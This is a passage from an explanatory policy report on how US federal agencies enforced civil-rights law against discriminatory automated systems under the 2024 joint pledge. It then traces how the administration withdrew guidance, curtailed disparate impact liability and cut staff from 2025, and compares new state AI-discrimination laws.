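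| May 2, 2024 | HUD guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements | Screening companies can be liable as well as landlords, and so can platforms whose ad systems exclude protected groups | The executive order set a 180-day deadline |
| May 6, 2024 | HHS rule under Section 1557 | Health providers with federal funding must try to identify patient care decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits, and reduce the risk of discrimination | HHS proposed it in 2022 |
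| August 7, 2024 | Six-agency rule on automated home valuations | Mortgage companies need quality controls for valuation models, including controls for compliance with discrimination law | Congress ordered quality standards in 2010; the agencies proposed the rule in 2023 |
| November 2024 | Education guidance on AI in schools | Hypothetical cases, such as a tool that wrongly flags English learners' essays as AI-written | The executive order called for resources within a year |
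| January 2025 | CFPB findings on AI credit models | Examiners told lenders to look for less discriminatory models | Regular supervision of lenders |

Only the HHS and home valuation rules created new binding duties. Neither could lead to many cases before the administration changed, because health providers had until May 1, 2025, to start identifying risky tools and reducing the risk, and the valuation rule took effect on October 1, 2025. HUD, Labor and Education explained duties they thought already existed.

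The most direct use of disparate impact analysis on complex models came from CFPB examiners, who can inspect a lender's model without suing. At some credit card lenders, they found scoring models that produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used publicly available software to search for alternative models and found some that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well. This resembles the last step of the trucking company example. The bureau published the findings without naming the lenders, as it normally does with supervisory work, so outsiders cannot check the models or learn what the lenders changed.

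### How much of this did the pledge cause?

Very little of what the agencies did can be traced to the pledge. The iTutorGroup and Rite Aid settlements and the SafeRent brief came before it. A judge had preliminarily approved the SafeRent settlement by April 25, 2024, according to GBLS's *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024). That was three weeks after the pledge, and lawyers usually need longer to negotiate a class settlement and bring it before a judge. The EEOC filed its Workday brief because Workday had asked for dismissal in March, and the agency had run an initiative on AI in hiring since October 2021. Most of the documents in the table resulted from the executive order or earlier rulemaking.

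A commentary published on JD Supra at the time similarly said the pledge offered no new guidance or approaches. It described the pledge as another development driven by the executive order, but also as an "emphatic indicator" of what the agencies would watch. HUD linked its advertising guidance to the pledge, but the order had already required that guidance. The pledge may have made some companies more careful or made it easier for agencies to share expertise, but a list of cases would not show either effect, and there is no good evidence of how large either was.

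### Why were there so few cases?

The best-supported explanation is that these cases take years. iTutorGroup allegedly rejected the applicants in March and April 2020. The EEOC sued two years later and announced the settlement in September 2023, even though the case involved an explicit age cutoff that an applicant had discovered. Rite Aid stopped using its system more than three years before the FTC's order. An investigation that began on the day of the pledge would probably not have reached a court by January 2025.

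Some evidence also suggests that the tools' opacity hinders enforcement, though most of it comes from private litigation. An applicant could expose iTutorGroup's age cutoff by changing a birth date, but cannot so easily test a model that weighs hundreds of details, and may not know that an employer used one. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explained in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it. Agencies have investigative powers that private plaintiffs lack, but they generally have to respect that privilege too.

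A New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), the city received only two complaints in two years. State auditors then checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed. The law differs from the federal ones, but its record suggests that few complaints don't necessarily mean few violations.

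Limited staff is a plausible explanation for the agencies' record in 2024, but a less well documented one. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes statisticians and labor economists as critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring technology. But the staff cuts it reports came after January 2025, so they cannot explain the 2024 record.

The agencies may also have preferred tools that took less work than lawsuits. A brief in someone else's lawsuit can shape the law without a full investigation, and a bank examiner can get a model changed without a public complaint. The SafeRent and Workday briefs and the CFPB's findings fit this explanation, although no agency has said it chose them over lawsuits. Alternatively, there may have been few cases because there was little unlawful discrimination to find. The CFPB's examiners did find troubling models, but nobody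 has measured how common such models are across hiring, housing and lending.

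## What became of the pledge after January 2025?

None of the nine agencies appears to have formally rescinded the pledge. The Justice Department labeled its announcement archived, the EEOC deleted its section on AI, and most of the others seem to have ignored the pledge. But by late 2026 the government had withdrawn, removed or cut back most of the documents and programs the pledge cited.

### Archived, deleted or ignored

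The Justice Department kept its press release on the pledge online under a banner warning that the information "may be outdated." It put the same banner on its *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights* web page, which Clarke had launched alongside the pledge. Both pages list their last update as the first week of February 2025. The CFPB marked its release on the 2023 statement as archived. As of June 2026, the FTC had not done the same with its own release.

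The EEOC went further and in January 2025 took down the AI section of its website, which had held its technical guidance and joint enforcement statements. When the National Law Review checked on March 21, 2026, the address still returned an error. The other five signers (Education, HHS, DHS, HUD and Labor) do not seem to have taken any public step on the pledge itself.

These agencies do sometimes formally retract joint statements. On August 25, 2026, seven agencies, including HUD, the CFPB and the Justice Department, rescinded a February 2022 statement on special purpose credit programs (NCUA (2026)). The 2022 statement had encouraged lenders to offer these programs, which are meant for groups that have had trouble getting credit. The agencies told lenders to stop relying on the statement, and officials called such programs illegal when they favor borrowers by race. The National Fair Housing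 Alliance replied that Congress had allowed these programs in ECOA (NFHA (2026)).

No agency has explained why the pledge was treated differently. One likely reason is that a bank could have cited the 2022 statement to defend a lending program, while no company could have used the pledge as a defense. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the CFPB and the Justice Department also withdrew a 2023 joint statement that warned lenders about considering immigration status, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. But that statement warned about a specific practice, and the pledge did not forbid any. The new administration has also had little reason to dispute the pledge's main claim, that existing law covers decisions made with software, although it disagrees with the previous administration about what that law requires.

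### The orders behind the change

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made AI "dominance" the government's goal. He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, the law firm Cooley attributed the disappearance of AI guidance from the EEOC and the Labor Department to the revocation and the new order.

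Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, probably mattered more to the pledge than changes in AI policy did, although it was not about AI. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to reconsider any rules that imposed it. Disparate impact is the main legal basis for challenging unintended bias in software. The order could stop federal agencies from enforcing disparate impact liability under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, though it could not repeal those laws.

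### What happened to the documents and programs

| Agency | What the pledge cited | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Two circulars on opaque credit models | The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025 |
| CFPB | A possible rule on data brokers | The CFPB proposed it in December 2024 and withdrew it on May 15, 2025 |
| CFPB and five others | A proposed rule on home valuation models | The agencies finished it in 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025 |
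| Justice | The SafeRent brief | It remains in the court record |
| Justice | The Consumer Protection Branch's work on AI scams | The department broke up the branch in 2025 and moved its work to other offices |
| EEOC | Two documents on hiring software | The EEOC removed both in January 2025 |
| FTC | A statement on the Passport settlement | The FTC loosened its position and modified Passport's obligations in August 2026 |
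| FTC | The Rite Aid facial recognition ban | Apparently unchanged, but Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025 |
| Education | Twelve regional civil rights offices | The department closed seven |
| HHS | A coming rule under Section 1557 | HHS finished it in 2024, and the duty to check decision tools began on May 1, 2025 |
| HHS | A transparency rule for health records software | HHS proposed in December 2025 to drop its AI requirements |
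| HHS | 2022 guidance on medical decision software | The Food and Drug Administration replaced it with a looser version in January 2026 |
| DHS | An internal AI policy, with a civil rights office to oversee compliance | The department moved in March 2025 to eliminate most of that office's jobs |
| HUD | A 2022 memo on tenant screening | HUD withdrew it, effective September 17, 2025 |
| Labor | An answer on AI hiring tools and new document demands for contractors | The president revoked the order behind most of the contractor office's powers in January 2025 |

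The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew 67 documents at once, including the bureau's two circulars. The list also included another circular, on algorithmic scores in hiring, and a rule on digital marketers that the bureau had promoted in 2023 as a protection against algorithms. The pledge was not on the list. In the Federal Register (2025), Vought wrote that the bureau would issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. None of his reasons concerned AI. He called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said the bureau would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

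The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. An applicant refused a car loan is still entitled to specific reasons, even if the bank's model is hard to explain. Her lawyer can no longer point the bank to a current public statement from a federal agency that complexity is no excuse, but may still be able to use the statement's reasoning in court. Within weeks, the National Consumer Law Center published advice on how to do so (NCLC (2025)).

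Vought also argued that the CFPB could do less because the FTC, the Justice Department and the states enforced many of the same laws. That argument has since weakened, because the FTC has renounced disparate impact claims and the Justice Department has lost most of its civil rights lawyers. Vought was also relying on the states' power to enforce federal consumer finance law. The documents the bureau withdrew included its explanation of that power, but the states still have it because it comes from a statute.

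The CFPB dropped its proposed data broker rule for different reasons. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), Vought wrote that the proposal no longer matched the bureau's reading of the Fair Credit Reporting Act and that commenters had questioned the bureau's authority to adopt much of it.

HUD's 2022 memo was mainly about criminal records but included a warning about screening algorithms. Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) explains that HUD withdrew guidance unless a statute called for it, it read the law correctly, and it made compliance easier. This test is hard for explanatory guidance to meet, because agencies usually write such guidance without a statute telling them to. In the same batch, HUD withdrew the April 2024 guidance on online housing advertisements that it had linked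 to the pledge. HUD published its formal notice of the withdrawals on April 6, 2026, more than six months after they took effect. It also urged companies to correct any violations that following the old guidance might have caused.

The FTC's part of the pledge had linked to a statement by Khan and two other commissioners on the Passport settlement. When the FTC renounced its unfairness theory of discrimination in August 2026, it agreed to modify "certain compliance-related obligations" for Passport, for another dealer, Napleton, and for a person formerly associated with Coulter. It did not announce it was canceling the settlements.

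Labor's contractor office lost legal authority as well as guidance. On January 21, 2025, Trump revoked a 1965 executive order that had barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, sex and other traits and had let the office review their hiring. The office can still enforce statutes that protect disabled workers and veterans, so it can act against a contractor whose AI tool screens out disabled applicants, but not against one whose tool screens out women. The EEOC could still pursue the second contractor under Title VII, but it would normally need a charge from a worker or a commissioner, whereas the contractor office had been able to choose which companies to review.

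One relevant EEOC document survived, the agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028. It lists discrimination through AI and other software as a priority, and only a vote of the commissioners can change it. The National Law Review found the plan still online in March 2026, but noted that AI was absent from the priorities the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, had described in public. An EEOC page on AI and disability was also still up, but it consisted of a video and broken links.

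### New rules on disparate impact

The agencies also began to change binding rules and which cases they pursued. In September 2025, HUD told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination over disparate impact claims, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. That month, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. When the agency closes a charge, they lose the free investigation but can still go to court.

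On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department published a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programs. People affected cannot sue instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI. If a police department uses a Justice Department grant to buy software that unintentionally harms Black residents more than others, those residents can no longer ask the Justice Department to act on the ground of disparate impact. They would need evidence of intent or a different law.

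On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). It reasoned that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, so its regulations added little. HUD normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment but allowed 30 this time, arguing that it had already heard from more than 10,000 commenters in 2021 and that deleting the regulations would affect nobody's rights. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

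HUD also said its regulations presumed discrimination whenever groups had different outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with HUD's summary of the regulations in the same proposal, where it says a practice with unequal effects "may still be lawful" if the defendant can justify it. HUD's point about the courts is stronger, since deleting a regulation cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision accepting disparate impact claims in housing. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* agreed that the protection would survive but warned that cases would become more complex. The regulations set out who must prove what, and without them each court would have to work that out from earlier rulings.

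In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, and two months later the Office of Legal Counsel agreed that ECOA does not cover it. The 1978 hiring guidelines were still in force in March 2026, but the Office of Legal Counsel has since declared them void and the EEOC plans to rescind them.

The administration argues that disparate impact liability "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions," in the words of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Critics answer that without such liability, discrimination will go unremedied when nobody can prove it was deliberate.

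### Fewer staff and fewer commissioners

Even an agency that wanted to investigate automated systems would now have fewer people to do it. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report based partly on interviews with more than 40 people, describes cuts at four of the signers between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75 percent of its attorneys. The Education Department moved to lay off nearly half of its civil rights staff in a single day. The EEOC's staffing fell to its lowest level in over 40 years. HUD's fair housing office also shrank sharply, and people who called its hotline in the spring of 2025 heard that the number was no longer in use.

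Human Rights Watch opposes the cuts, but the scale of the losses would matter under any enforcement policy. Even a case of intentional discrimination may require statisticians and people who can examine a model if the employer denies telling the software to favor anyone.

The president also removed officials whom earlier presidents had generally left in place. In late January 2025 he dismissed two Democratic commissioners at the EEOC, including Charlotte Burrows, who had signed the pledge as its chair. The agency then had too few commissioners to vote on major policy until October. He dismissed Rohit Chopra from the CFPB in February and the FTC's two remaining Democrats in March. The FTC voted 2–0 to renounce disparate impact in August 2026, with no minority-party commissioner left to write a dissent as Ferguson had in 2024.

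It is hard to tell how much discrimination now goes uninvestigated. HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their complaint data with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) for its annual report, the first refusal since the series began in 1996. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) therefore counts only complaints that private groups and the Justice Department handled, using the department's public website for its share. These complaints fell about 13 percent, from 24,001 in 2024 to 20,805 in 2025. NFHA warned against reading this as a drop in discrimination, because federal funding cuts had forced some member groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. The figures cover all kinds of housing discrimination, so they cannot show what happened to complaints about software.

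### What still applies

Congress has not repealed any of the main statutes behind the pledge. Federal agencies can still bring cases over intentional discrimination, and the FTC said it would continue to do so under ECOA. An employer that programmed its software to reject older applicants, as the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of doing, would still face federal enforcement. People can still bring their own disparate impact claims over jobs and housing, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are doing.

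State law offers another route, but it depends heavily on where a person lives. This applies to the earlier example of the trucking company whose software unintentionally passed fewer women than men.

California regulations in force since October 1, 2025, bar employers from using automated systems that have an unjustified disparate impact. They can also make the software's vendor liable as the employer's agent. Employers must keep records on these systems for four years, so a rejected applicant who sues can request them. The rules treat evidence of bias testing as relevant to a claim, so a company that tested and fixed its tool would be in a better position than one that did no testing.

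Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever its purpose. Employers must also tell applicants and employees when they use AI. Penalties can reach $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders.

A Texas law that took effect the same day takes the opposite approach. It bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. The trucking company would probably not be liable under this law, although a woman in Texas could still sue the company under Title VII. The Texas standard is close to the one the Trump administration favors nationally.

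Colorado's 2024 law imposes a duty of care on companies that use high-risk AI in employment, lending, housing and similar decisions. They must take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the system's effects and notify the people it affects. A company that follows a recognized federal framework for managing AI risk has a defense. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, so it had not yet taken effect when the National Law Review compared the four states in March.

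An executive order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025, also targeted that law. He argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told federal officials to identify laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

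On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026). They wrote that both federal and state protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them.
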